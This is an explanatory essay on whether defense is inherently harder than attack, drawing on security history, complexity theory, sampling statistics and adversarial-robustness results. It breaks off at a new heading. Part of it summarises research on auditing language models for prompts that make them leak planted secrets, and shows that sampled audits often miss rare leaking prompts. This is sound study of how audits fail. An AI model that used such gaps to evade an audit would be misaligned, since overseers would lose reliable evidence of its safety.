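# Finding one threat and ruling out all threats: is defense harder than attack?

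## The claim and the terms it uses

People in security say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. A burglar needs only one window that opens, so the owner of the house has to check every window. The asymmetry argument extends this observation to catastrophes in general. Suppose that safety means that no threat works, and that showing this is far harder than finding one that does. Then defense is harder than attack, and perhaps no defender can ever guarantee safety.

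A common hope about artificial intelligence is that an aligned superintelligence could deal with the other existential risks. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, and it is aligned if it reliably pursues what people want from it. Existential risks are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts, and hostile AI systems that somebody else builds. If the asymmetry argument is sound, even a perfectly aligned superintelligence could not guarantee success against these risks, because the obstacle would lie in the form of the task and a more intelligent defender would face it too.

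### Where the saying comes from

Shortly before 3 a.m. on 12 October 1984, a bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and most of her Cabinet were staying for the Conservative Party conference. The Provisional IRA, a paramilitary group fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, had planted it. The Home Secretary, Leon Brittan, later told the House of Commons that the purpose was to kill the majority of the Cabinet (Hansard, 1984). Five people died. Thatcher narrowly escaped injury. Tytler reported for *The Times* that she had been in her bathroom only moments before the blast wrecked it (*Remarks following Brighton bomb*, 1984).

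The IRA claimed the attack later that morning. Mac Eoin (2001) quotes the key sentence of its statement as "we only have to be lucky once- you will have to be lucky always" in *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, an anniversary article for the republican newspaper *An Phoblacht*. The Irish news site The Journal prints the same words with a semicolon, and *Thatcher, IRA Trade Barbs as Tories Meet in Brighton*, a 1988 *Los Angeles Times* report, repeats the first half. The original is therefore about luck, and the versions in which the attacker must "succeed" or "be right" once are later paraphrases.

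British officials more or less conceded the point at the time. *IRA bomb kills 3 at Brighton* (Riddell, Brown and Wood, 1984), published in the *Financial Times* the day after the bombing, reported that the bombers had found a gap in the precautions. The chief constable of Sussex said that his officers could not search everyone entering or leaving the hotel, and indicated that they had planned mainly for a protest by striking miners. They had not discounted a bomb, but the Grand had no metal detectors and nobody searched bags there. When the conference returned to Brighton four years later, more than 1,500 police officers guarded it, and the IRA said it was delighted at the expense.

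The IRA never killed Thatcher, who left office in 1990 and died of a stroke in 2013. One case proves little about the general rule, though it illustrates that having to be lucky always puts a burden on the defender but doesn't mean the defender will eventually fail.

In computer security, the same idea is called the "defender's dilemma". An early use is in *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a manual for programmers by Michael Howard and David LeBlanc, though it is unclear whether they coined the name. The book's contents list on the website of the technical publisher O'Reilly includes a section titled "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", which lists four principles. The defender must defend all points, while the attacker can choose the weakest. The defender can defend only against known attacks, while the attacker can look for unknown flaws. The defender must be constantly vigilant,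 while the attacker can strike at will. The fourth principle is that the defender must play by the rules.

The IEEE's 2003 review of *Writing Secure Code* disputed the list, citing the principle about known attacks as an example of why programmers need a "design basis". The reasoning is presumably that a programmer who first specifies what a program may do can make it refuse everything else, including attacks no one has seen before.

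Later wordings vary. In a University of Texas lecture, *Why Security is Hard*, the defender must eliminate all exploitable vulnerabilities, while the attacker needs to find one. The security executive Lenny Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, gives the version in which the defender must be right all the time, then rejects it as an oversimplification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) starts from the claim that the attacker needs one working path while the defender must address every path to every objective. It immediately relaxes the defender's requirement to making an informed decision about each path, knowing that the attacker will pick from those with the weakest controls.

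These versions run two different claims together. The IRA was counting occasions: the same target, attacked again and again. The programmers' first principle counts points of entry at a single moment. One formula covers both. If an attacker has *n* independent chances and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The Cloud Security Alliance works this out for 100 paths into a computer system, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and gets about 9.5%. A hundred yearly attempts at the same odds would give the same figure. (The Alliance presents its numbers as illustrations, not measurements, and notes that real paths share components and so are not independent.)

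If *p* stays fixed, the total chance of disaster approaches certainty as *n* grows, which is the pessimistic reading of "lucky always". But *p* can fall over time. If the chance of disaster is 1% in the first year and defenders halve it every year after that, the total over all future years stays below 2%. A defender who must succeed every time, forever, can therefore have excellent odds if the defense improves quickly enough.

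### The argument in five premises

An existential claim (the term is unrelated to existential risk) is a claim that at least one case has some property, such as "some key on this ring opens the door". A universal claim is a claim about every case, such as "no key on this ring opens the door". These two examples negate each other, so exactly one is true. One key that opens the door is enough to prove the existential claim, and anyone can check it in seconds. Logicians call such a case a witness. Trying one key and failing does not prove the universal claim, because another key on the ring might still work.

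The threat space, which corresponds to the ring of keys, is the set of possible threats that a safety claim covers. People often leave it unstated, though it matters a good deal. "No large asteroid will hit the Earth this century" covers a fairly definite population of objects, while "Nothing will wipe out humanity this century" covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

The asymmetry argument then runs as follows.

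1. A catastrophe needs only one workable threat.
2. Safety needs there to be no workable threat.
3. Establishing a universal claim over a large space is generally harder than establishing an existential one.
4. The threat space that humanity faces is large and unstructured enough for this general rule to apply.
5. Protecting humanity depends on establishing the universal claim.

Therefore no defender, however capable, can assure safety.

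Premises 1 and 2 are close to definitions, though stricter than they look. A workable threat harms nobody until nature delivers it or a person carries it out. A world with a feasible doomsday method, but nobody with both the wish and the means to use it, is therefore unsafe by premise 2 even though it may stay unharmed. Premise 2 is about whether workable threats exist, while premise 5 is about whether anyone can show that they don't, just as a building may be secure even if nobody has proved it.

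Premise 3 has a counterpart in complexity theory, the suspected difference between NP and coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have such proofs. The word "generally" in the premise is important because some universal claims over enormous spaces are trivial to prove. For example, no even number greater than 2 is prime, since 2 divides all of them. The space is infinite, but its structure lets a single argument cover every case.

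Premise 4 is therefore needed, and it is a claim about the world, not about logic. Computer security offers the best-known illustration of a space without such a shortcut. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, imagined an attacker, Paddy, who finds one flaw a year in a large piece of software, and a defender, Brian, who has ten million hours of testing a year and finds 100,000. After a year, the chance that Brian has found Paddy's flaw is only 10%. Anderson concluded that even a moderately resourced attacker can break anything large and complex, provided that the software contains enough different flaws for different testers to find different ones. His numbers imply about a million flaws. An invented example about software can't settle whether the ways of destroying humanity resemble a million scattered bugs or a much shorter list.

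The premises also fall short of the conclusion, because premise 3 implies only that defense is harder than attack, not that it is impossible. A much harder task can still be possible for a sufficiently capable agent, and a superintelligence would be one. To support the conclusion, premise 4 has to mean that the threat space is so large and shapeless that no physically possible defender could cover it. Someone who accepts only the weaker reading can conclude that defense takes more resources than attack, but a defender with far greater resources might still win.

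### Natural, accidental and adversarial threats

How much an incomplete defense helps depends partly on where the threat comes from. Natural threats, such as an asteroid on a collision course, arise without human action. Accidental threats come from people who don't intend the harm, as when a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory. Adversarial threats come from agents who choose their method in view of the defense, such as someone who deliberately releases a virus strain chosen because existing vaccines do not stop it.

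Suppose that defenders face 100 equally likely hazards and neutralize 99 of them. If the hazards are natural or accidental, 99% of the risk is gone, because an asteroid's path, for example, doesn't depend on which asteroids a survey has missed. If an attacker knows which hazard remains and can use it, neutralizing the other 99 reduces the risk very little. The Texas lecture describes this situation with a phrase from Anderson's "Programming Satan's Computer", in which a program has to run in an environment that works against it with malice and intelligence.

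The Cloud Security Alliance gives an example in which an attacker can choose between two routes to a company's data. Attacking the database directly has a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tricking a developer by email and then using the passwords saved on the developer's machine has a 0.045% chance. The attacker takes the second route, so further work on securing the database barely changes the odds of a breach.

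Still, the all-knowing attacker is an extreme case. Zeltser cites another security specialist, David Bianco, who observes that attackers usually have imperfect knowledge of the systems they attack. The more an attacker has to guess where the gap is, the more he resembles a natural hazard, and the more credit the defender gets for the other 99.

### Three things that "ruling out" can mean

That leaves premise 5, which is unclear because "ruling out a threat" can mean three different things. The example of a locked building shows how they differ.

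The owner might try to prove absence, meaning that no way in exists. This is the universal claim in the argument. The owner would have to list every door, window, duct and roof panel and show that nobody can get through any of them. The proof fails if the list misses a way in, and a proof about walls and locks doesn't cover a guard who takes a bribe. According to the Texas lecture, the hardest thing about security is convincing yourself that you have thought of every attack before the attacker does.

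Alternatively, the owner might put a bound on the probability of a break-in, such as less than 1 in 1,000 over the next year. The evidence could be burglary records for similar buildings, or the results of hiring professionals to try to get in. Such a bound can hold even if there are ways in that nobody has noticed, as long as burglars seldom find them. But the evidence comes from past attempts, so it can be a poor guide if burglars get a new tool or a new reason to want what is inside. The period also matters, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 every year comes to about 9.5% over a century.

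Or the owner might accept that somebody will get in sooner or later and concentrate on preventing harm, with an alarm, a guard and a strongroom. The owner then does not need to know which window the thief will use. The same approach can work against many attacks on computer networks. *The Defender's Dilemma*, a RAND Corporation study by Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), describes two important stages of such attacks. The attacker first takes over somebody's computer and then has to move through the network to the real target. A defender who misses the first stage can still stop the second. The security specialist Richard Bejtlich called the attacker's side of this the "intruder's dilemma". The method depends on speed, because an alarm is no use if the thief is gone before the guard arrives.

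An alert guard may keep a building with an obvious broken window from ever losing anything. Even provably solid walls may not stop an employee with a key from taking everything in a vault.

If ruling out all threats means proving that none exist, premise 5 is true almost by definition, but few organizations hold themselves to that standard. Libicki and colleagues treat the lowest combined cost of defenses and expected losses as the proper goal of a security program, which allows for some successful attacks. They add that hackers weigh costs too, so a system can be safe from many of them because breaking in is not worth the effort.

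That standard suits losses that an organization can survive and learn from. Extinction is not such a loss, so the fact that companies easily live with break-ins does not refute premise 5. Libicki and colleagues also make an exception that favors the asymmetry argument. They say that a system has to be close to impenetrable to be secure against a state intelligence service determined to get in. A defender of humanity who gives up on proving that no threat exists would have to show either that the probability of catastrophe stays very low for a very long time, even against such opponents, or that the response will reliably come before the harm is irreversible.

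## Finding one case and excluding all cases in complexity theory

According to premise 3, a universal claim over a large space is generally harder to establish than an existential one. Computational complexity theory, the study of how the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size, has a precise version of this idea, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Even if it is true, it supports weaker conclusions about attack and defense than people tend to draw from it.

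### A formula worked by hand

The standard example is Boolean satisfiability. A Boolean variable is either true or false, and a formula lists conditions on several variables. The question is whether some assignment of values meets every condition. Take three variables and three conditions:

1. *x* or *y*
2. not *x*, or *z*
3. not *y*, or not *z*

Setting *x* to true, *y* to false and *z* to true satisfies every condition. Condition 1 holds because *x* is true, condition 2 because *z* is true, and condition 3 because *y* is false. This assignment is a witness, and checking it took one pass through the list.

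Now add two more conditions:

4. not *x*, or *y*
5. *x* or *z*

The old assignment breaks condition 4. Trying all eight combinations would show that none works, but a shorter argument needs only two cases. If *x* is true, condition 2 forces *z* to be true and condition 4 forces *y* to be true, but condition 3 forbids *y* and *z* from both being true. If *x* is false, conditions 1 and 5 force *y* and *z* to be true, which condition 3 again forbids. This argument is a certificate of absence, a short, checkable proof that no witness exists.

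With 300 variables there are 2^300 assignments, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A satisfying assignment is still only 300 values long, and checking it still takes one pass. Proofs that no assignment works come with no such guarantee. The case-splitting may go on until the proof is about as long as the list of assignments, and nobody knows a way of writing proofs that stays short for every unsatisfiable formula. (The example was easy partly because each condition mentions only two variables, and there is a fast method for all formulas of that kind. With three variables per condition the difficulty returns.)

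How long a proof must be also depends on the kinds of steps it can use. Counting shows that thirteen pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only twelve holes. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, wrote this problem as a formula with 156 variables and gave it to a satisfiability solver, which hit 26.8 million dead ends before it established that no assignment satisfies the formula. With seven holes, it hit about 7,000. The solver reasons in small logical steps, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that proofs of this fact built from such steps must grow exponentially with the number of holes. Cook, Coullard and Turán found in 1987 that the proofs stay short if they can also add inequalities.

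The same experiment covered 404 formulas. With a limit of one million dead ends, the solver left 46 unsettled. Raising the limit to 300 million settled 44 of those, all unsatisfiable. All 46 came from pigeonhole puzzles and another family that is contradictory by construction, so they are only weak evidence that unsatisfiable formulas are harder in general. The solver settled all 200 random formulas, half of them satisfiable, within the lower limit.

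### P, NP and coNP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. "Quickly" in the definitions of NP and coNP also means in polynomial time.

A problem is in NP if it has a fast checking procedure, called a verifier, that takes a case and a proposed proof and accepts some proof exactly when the answer for that case is yes. *Intrinsic Information Flow in Structureless NP Search* (2026) gives the example of a library with one page for every string of *N* bits, where at most one page has a mark left by a booklouse (psocid). Someone who has found the mark can prove it with a page number and a photograph, but someone who believes there is no mark can prove it only with photographs of all 2^*N* pages.

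The question "is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment proves that the answer is "yes" and can be checked quickly. The same assignment proves that the answer to "is this formula unsatisfiable?" is "no", which puts that question in coNP.

A reduction is a fast translation that turns each case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. If formulas can be reduced to attack problems, a fast method for deciding whether an attack exists would also give a fast method for satisfiability. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin proved in the early 1970s that satisfiability is NP-complete. It follows that unsatisfiability is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it. A general method of writing short certificates for unsatisfiable formulas would therefore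 supply them for every problem in coNP.

If NP = coNP, such a method would exist. Every true statement of the form "no witness exists" would have a short proof, provided that candidate witnesses can be checked quickly. Proving to someone else that no witness exists would then be as easy as proving that one does, and premise 3 would no longer have a counterpart in complexity theory.

If P equaled NP, NP would also equal coNP, because an algorithm that quickly decides whether a witness exists can just as quickly report the opposite answer. As far as anyone knows, the reverse does not follow, since every unsatisfiable formula might have a short proof that is extremely hard to find. Premise 3 therefore corresponds to a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, and a proof of P ≠ NP would leave it open.

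Neither conjecture has a proof. Most computer scientists expect that P ≠ NP, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*. The nearest recent result is on VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative that Leslie Valiant formulated in 1979. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of it on 23 November 2026, according to the Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). VP ≠ VNP does not imply P ≠ NP. Varun Kanade of Oxford thinks the work may bring researchers closer to P versus NP but that new approaches will probably be necessary, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*.

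Valiant's hypothesis is a universal claim that no small arithmetic circuits compute certain polynomials. If the proofs hold up, they rule out infinitely many possible circuits. Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Three independently built checkers have accepted Anthropic's proof, according to Root.cz. Anthropic acknowledged that no human mathematician had yet checked it.

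### Results about attack and defense

Satisfiability represents attack and defense only abstractly, but some researchers have proved the same pair of results about security directly. Feng and Stiller studied whether a language model will reveal a secret. They fix the set of permitted prompts, the way the model turns a prompt into an output, and a "judge", which is a fast test for whether an output counts as a leak. When the model involves no randomness, deciding whether some prompt causes a leak is NP-complete, and certifying that no prompt does is coNP-complete.

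Deciding whether a leaking prompt exists is in NP, because such a prompt is a short proof that one can check by running the model on it and applying the judge. To show that the problem is NP-complete, Feng and Stiller construct a small model from any given formula. The model reads the prompt as a list of true and false values and prints the secret exactly when those values satisfy the formula, so a leaking prompt exists if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Therefore, no system of short, quickly checkable certificates can cover every safe model unless NP = coNP.

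The results change if the model makes random choices and the requirement is only that no prompt causes a leak with a probability above some cutoff, say 1%. This is the second kind of "ruling out", a bound on probability. One observed leak no longer refutes the claim, since it may have been a rare draw. Confirming a violation exactly requires counting how many of the possible random draws produce a leak. In the worst case, this counting problem is probably harder than anything in NP even for a single given prompt, and certifying the exact bound for all prompts is correspondingly harder than certifying zero leaks.

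An approximate bound avoids this problem for someone reporting a violation. Suppose the worst prompt is known to leak either more than 60% of the time or less than 40%. By the bound Feng and Stiller use, 100 independent runs of a suspect prompt have at most about a 14% chance of putting it on the wrong side of 50%. Showing that no prompt exceeds the cutoff still requires proving something about all prompts.

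In *Elastic Restaking Networks*, Bar-Zur and Eyal (2025) found the same pattern in a setting where the attackers want money. Many blockchain services require their operators, called validators, to put down deposits that they forfeit if they cheat. In a restaking network, one deposit can back several services. Suppose a validator pledges the same $10 million to three services, and cheating any one of them yields $4 million but forfeits the whole deposit. Cheating one or two services loses money, but cheating all three brings in $12 million and still forfeits only $10 million.

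With many validators and services, the number of combinations grows very quickly. Bar-Zur and Eyal proved that deciding whether a profitable attack on a restaking network exists is NP-complete, so deciding whether the network is secure is coNP-complete. Restaking networks held more than $20 billion in deposits at the time. A quick arithmetic test guarantees security when a network passes it, but a network that fails may or may not be secure.

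Attacks do not always have short descriptions. A cryptographic protocol is a set of rules for exchanging messages, and it is insecure if some run of it lets an intruder learn a secret. The intruder may send messages of any size, so even the smallest attack might be enormous. *Insecurity problem for assertions remains in NP* (Ramanujam, Sundararajan and Suresh, 2023) describes how earlier researchers dealt with this when the number of sessions is limited. If the honest participants never look inside some part of a message, the intruder can replace that part with a single symbol and the attack still works. Repeating the replacement shrinks any attack to a modest size, so deciding whether a protocol is insecure is in NP. The paper extends this result to protocols in which participants also send certain logical statements about the messages.

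### What these results leave open

None of these theorems makes the attacker's search easy. NP-completeness means that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm finds an attack in every system that has one. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) describes a case where both sides face such a problem. An attacker picks one route through a network, knowing that the defender chooses at random from a given list of detection plans. Finding the best route is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and so is finding the defender's best reply to an attacker who randomizes. The burglar's search for an open window is easy because there are few windows and trying one takes seconds, whereas theorems about NP guarantee only that each try is quick.

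They also do not imply that it takes longer to find out that no attack exists than to find out that one does. If a program always decides correctly within an hour whether a system has an attack, it also decides within that hour whether the system has none. The worst-case running time of a deterministic algorithm is therefore the same for both questions. *Verification and Attack Synthesis for Network Protocols* (2025) describes a procedure that answers both questions by either constructing an attacker or returning "no attack exists". The procedure is proven never to give the second answer when an attacker of the specified type exists.

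The suspected gap is in the evidence the program can produce. An attack it finds is itself the evidence, but if it finds none, it may have no evidence shorter than the record of its entire run. This is a serious problem for a defender who has to convince a skeptic, unless the skeptic can question the prover in a suitable interactive procedure. A defender who only wants to know the answer and trusts the computation doesn't have this problem. "Establishing" in premise 3 can mean either proving something to others or finding it out, and NP ≠ coNP supports only the first reading.

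Completeness is also a statement about the worst case. Feng and Stiller designed the miniature models in their proof to encode hard formulas, and they do not claim that ordinary language models behave the same way. A system's builder can sometimes arrange for a certificate of absence from the start. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes a decoy in a program's code that looks dangerous but that no input can reach. The program reaches the decoy only if its input *x* makes *x*² leave the same remainder as *A* when divided by *N*, where *A* and *N* are published numbers. The defender made *N* by multiplying two secret primes, and chose *A* so that no square leaves the same remainder as *A* when divided by either prime.

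For example, let *N* = 21 = 3 × 7 and *A* = 5. If *x*² left remainder 5 when divided by 21, it would leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. But a square divided by 3 always leaves 0 or 1, so this short proof rules out every integer *x*. When the primes have hundreds of digits, the defender still has a short proof, but an attacker who knows only *N* and *A* has no known fast method for solving the problem.

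The theorems also require a formally specified space and a fast test for whether a case is a threat. Feng and Stiller's judge provides that test, and they note that a leak in a form no efficient decoder can recognize falls outside their model. Nobody has such a test for pathogens or weapons that don't exist yet. This could be worse for the defender, who can't even write down the universal claim. But it also weakens the appeal to complexity theory, because an attacker without a fast test also lacks a witness that can be checked quickly, and may need years of experiments to learn whether a method works.

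### Programs without limits

Every problem so far has had a limit on the length of a prompt or the number of sessions. Without such limits, the gap between showing that a case exists and showing that none exists has been proved and is no longer just a conjecture.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to every question about what programs compute, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, there is no perfect detector for programs that leak a secret. Given any program *Q*, we can write a new program that runs *Q* without showing its output and then prints the secret. The new program leaks if and only if *Q* stops, so a perfect detector could tell us whether each *Q* stops, which Turing proved impossible.

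If some input makes a program leak, a searcher will eventually find it by running the program on more and more inputs for longer and longer. No procedure can similarly confirm the safety of every safe program. Any reliable proof system therefore leaves some safe programs without a proof of safety. Otherwise, a computer could alternate between looking for a leak and looking for a proof until it found one, which would make it a perfect detector, and that is impossible. Ramanujam and colleagues note that the insecurity problem for security protocols is also undecidable in general when sessions and message sizes have no limits.

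This is the strongest support for premise 3 in theoretical computer science, but it concerns a single method that must work for all programs. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe, or from running only programs that come with a proof. It also assumes unlimited memory and time. For a machine with finite memory, absence is decidable in principle, though the computation may take far too long.

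### The cost of blind search

In complexity theory, the searcher can usually read the formula or code and reason about it. Suppose instead that *k* of *N* cases are workable threats, and that the only way to learn about a case is to try it. An attacker tries cases in random order, without repeats. How many must he try, on average, to find a workable threat?

Imagine that the whole list is in its random order. The *k* threats divide the *N* − *k* harmless cases into *k* + 1 groups, one before the first threat, one after the last, and the rest in between. By symmetry all the groups have the same average size, (*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1). The attacker goes through the first group and then hits a threat, so the expected number of tries is

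(*N* − *k*)/(*k* + 1) + 1 = (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1).

To be certain there are no threats, a defender has to try all *N* cases. Feng and Stiller prove the corresponding result for any deterministic auditor who sees only the outcomes. If one case remains untried, it could be the only threat, and the auditor would have seen the same results if there were no threats.

Let *N* be 2^20, or 1,048,576. If 1,023 cases are threats, the attacker needs about 1,024 tries on average, and the defender's task is 1,024 times as large. If only one case is a threat, the attacker needs about 524,000 tries on average, and the defender's task is only twice as large. The attacker therefore has a big advantage only when there are many threats. Ross Anderson's example also depends on this, since Paddy finds a flaw so easily only because the software has so many.

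A factor of two can still matter if both sides have similar resources, but it is little reason to think defense is hopeless. A defender with ten times the attacker's resources would easily overcome it. When threats are very rare, the larger worry is that both sides face a huge search and the attacker gets lucky. Clues also change the numbers, because an attacker who knows which cases look promising can skip most of the list. A defender with the same clues can start with those cases but must still rule out the rest to be certain.

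### What a clean sample shows

A defender who can't try everything can test a sample. Suppose that each test independently turns up a failure with probability *p*. The chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a bound at 95% confidence, find the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is approximately 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 300 clean tests, a failure rate above 1% is implausible, because it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

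The bound applies to the average failure rate for cases chosen in the same way as the tests. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that no failures exist. A low average rate offers little protection against an attacker who can find a rare failing case and use it every time.

Random sampling detects threats quickly when they are common but is nearly useless when they are rare. In the list of 1,048,576 cases, about 3,070 random tries that find no threat are enough to make it implausible that the list contains 1,023 threats. If the list contains only one threat, the defender needs about 996,000 tries to have a 95% chance of finding it.

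The audit by Feng and Stiller makes it possible to measure what a sample misses, because they also have the complete answer. They planted fictitious secrets in language models and paired each secret with particular versions of the models. For each of 48 pairs they ran a full list of 4,096 prompts and recorded every output. Thirty pairs leaked at least once. Feng and Stiller then calculated what would happen if an auditor picked 256 of the 4,096 records at random for each of those 30 pairs. The auditor would see no leak at all for an expected 41.06% of them, or about 12 pairs. (This figure is an exact expectation from the complete records, so it has no sampling error, but it applies only to these models and this list.)

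Thirteen of the 30 pairs had only seven or fewer leaking prompts, and these pairs account for more than 10 of the 12 expected misses. Feng and Stiller's formula gives the chance of a miss for any number of leaking prompts. They also calculated the random sample size needed to find at least one leak with 95% probability.

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that a sample of 256 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
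|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |

An auditor who gets 256 clean results can be 95% confident only that no more than 46 prompts in the list leak. The rule of three gives nearly the same limit, 48, which is 3/256 of 4,096.

Feng and Stiller tried selecting records with a rule that favored prompts similar to those that had already leaked. With 256 selections per pair, it typically recovered about 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with 6% for random selection. But it found no leaks in about 43% of the leaking pairs, a slightly higher miss rate than random selection would have on average. The rule can't guide the search until a first leak is found, so it doesn't help with pairs that have only one leaking prompt.

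Even the complete check covers only the prompts on the list, under the conditions of the test. When Feng and Stiller ran the same prompts in batches of eight instead of one at a time, 31 pairs leaked instead of 30. The extra pair leaked on one prompt in the batched run and on none in the one-at-a-time run. The one-at-a-time check of all 4,096 prompts had therefore classified that pair's secret as safe, but a separate search with different prompts also recovered it.

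## Designing a defense, and when the gap widens, closes or reverses

The complexity results so far are about deciding whether some attack works on an existing system, such as a language model or a restaking network. A defender often has to choose the system too, which makes the job harder. But a defender who can inspect each attack as it arrives may have an easier job than the attacker.

### One defense against every attack

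Suppose a locksmith can set each of 20 pins in a lock to one of two heights, which gives 2^20 possible locks, or about a million. A burglar has a large ring of keys, and the locksmith wants to know whether any setting of the pins would keep out every key on the ring. The claim that such a setting exists is existential about locks and universal about keys, so refuting it may take a different key for each of the million locks.

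Σ₂ᵖ (pronounced "sigma two P") is the class of yes-or-no problems where the answer is yes exactly when there is a short *d* such that, for every short *a*, a fast test accepts the pair (*d*, *a*). In security, *d* is a defense, *a* is an attack, and the test checks that *d* stops *a*. Σ₂ᵖ contains every problem in NP, because the test can ignore *a*, and every problem in coNP, because the test can ignore *d*.

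Further alternations give the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. NP is its first level, Σ₁ᵖ. Problems in the third, Σ₃ᵖ, have the form "there is a *d* such that for all *a* there is a *b*". Most complexity theorists expect each level to contain problems that the level below does not, though nobody has proved it. If NP equaled coNP, the hierarchy would collapse to NP. The claim "no attack beats *d*" would then have a short proof, so *d* and that proof would together form a short proof that a good defense exists.

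*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) shows that attack and defense fall on different levels of the polynomial hierarchy for ReLU classifiers. These are a common kind of neural network, made of additions, multiplications by constants, and the function max(*x*, 0), that gives each input a label, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. The attacker wants to change an input's label by changing the input by at most some small amount ε. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete, and certifying that it is impossible is coNP-complete, as with leaking prompts. Deciding whether the network has parameters that make it resist every such change is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even if only one input needs protection.

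The proof builds a formula into the network. The trainer sets the variables stored as parameters, and the attacker sets the variables that come in as input. Good parameters exist exactly when the trainer can choose values that keep the formula true whatever the attacker does. Marro and Lombardi chose these networks for the proof, so we can't infer from the theorem how hard it is to protect an ordinary image classifier. A network that gives all inputs the same label resists every attack of this kind, so the problem has to include a test of which parameters are acceptable.

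Marro and Lombardi think the gap helps explain why researchers keep breaking published defenses. For example, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published defensive distillation in 2016, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke it the same year. These failures fit the theorem, but they also have simpler explanations, some of which Marro and Lombardi list. Attackers can query the finished system and concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect many inputs without making the classifier much less accurate.

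The extra difficulty comes from having to commit first, and sometimes the attacker commits first. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy and PSPACE for many natural problems* (Grüne, Johannes and colleagues, 2026) discusses a game about cliques, which are groups in which every pair is directly linked. For example, a defender might need three radio stations that are all directly linked to each other, after an attacker has had the chance to destroy one. There are four stations, A, B, C and D, and every pair except A and D is linked. If the attacker destroys A, the defender can use B, C and D, but if the attacker destroys B, the defender has no working trio because A and D aren't linked.

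In large networks, the attacker's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, because he must find a set of stations whose loss breaks every clique of the required size. The defender only has to find one surviving clique, which is a problem in NP. Grüne and colleagues prove similar results for games based on at least 26 classic problems. If the two sides take turns protecting and destroying parts of a network, a game with *k* moves is complete for level *k* of the hierarchy. With no fixed limit on the number of moves, the games are complete for PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

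### Checking each input as it arrives

Marro and Lombardi also describe Counter-Attack, a defense that acts last. It tries to attack each input as it arrives. If another input within distance ε has a different label, Counter-Attack flags the original input and passes it to a person or to a slower, more reliable model. Otherwise it returns the network's label.

Suppose a classifier labels numbers below 10 "safe" and all other numbers "unsafe", and ε is 1. An attacker changes 10.4 to 9.6 to get the label "safe". Counter-Attack searches between 8.6 and 10.6, finds numbers labeled "unsafe", and flags the input. The same happens whenever a change of size ε or less alters the label, because the original input is within the search range and has a different label.

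The attacker can still succeed with a larger change. If he submits 8.9, every number within 1 of it is labeled "safe", so Counter-Attack lets it through. In general, he needs an altered input that shares its wrong label with every input within ε of it. Finding one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, while Counter-Attack only has to solve an NP-complete problem.

Counter-Attack swaps the attacker's and defender's problems. Designing a robust network meant finding one set of parameters that works for all inputs, but Counter-Attack only has to check whether a single input has a certain kind of neighbor. The attacker must now commit to an input before that check, so the "for all" becomes part of the attacker's problem. The gap can't become wider than this one level of the hierarchy. If the defended classifier ran in polynomial time, anyone could quickly check a proposed attack, and finding attacks would be in NP.

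The drawback is that the defender must solve a hard problem for every input, while the attacker may need to solve one only once. Marro and Lombardi ran an exact solver on about 2,300 images from each of two standard collections. Although their networks were small, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, the whole experiment took about 45,000 core-hours. A set of seven faster, inexact attacks overestimated the distance to the nearest differently labeled image by only 2% to 5% on average, and one version ran in about eight hours on a single computer. But when an inexact search finds no differently labeled image nearby, one may still exist.

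Another drawback is false alarms. In the example with numbers, Counter-Attack also flags honest inputs between 9 and 11. If a network has weak spots everywhere, Counter-Attack flags every input, so it can supplement robust training but not replace it. It also protects only against small changes, and Marro and Lombardi expect that attackers who can make changes much larger than ε will often fool it easily. Finally, it works only if the threat has to pass through the check before it can do harm, which is true of an image sent to a classifier but not of a virus released in a city.

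### Choosing from a short list

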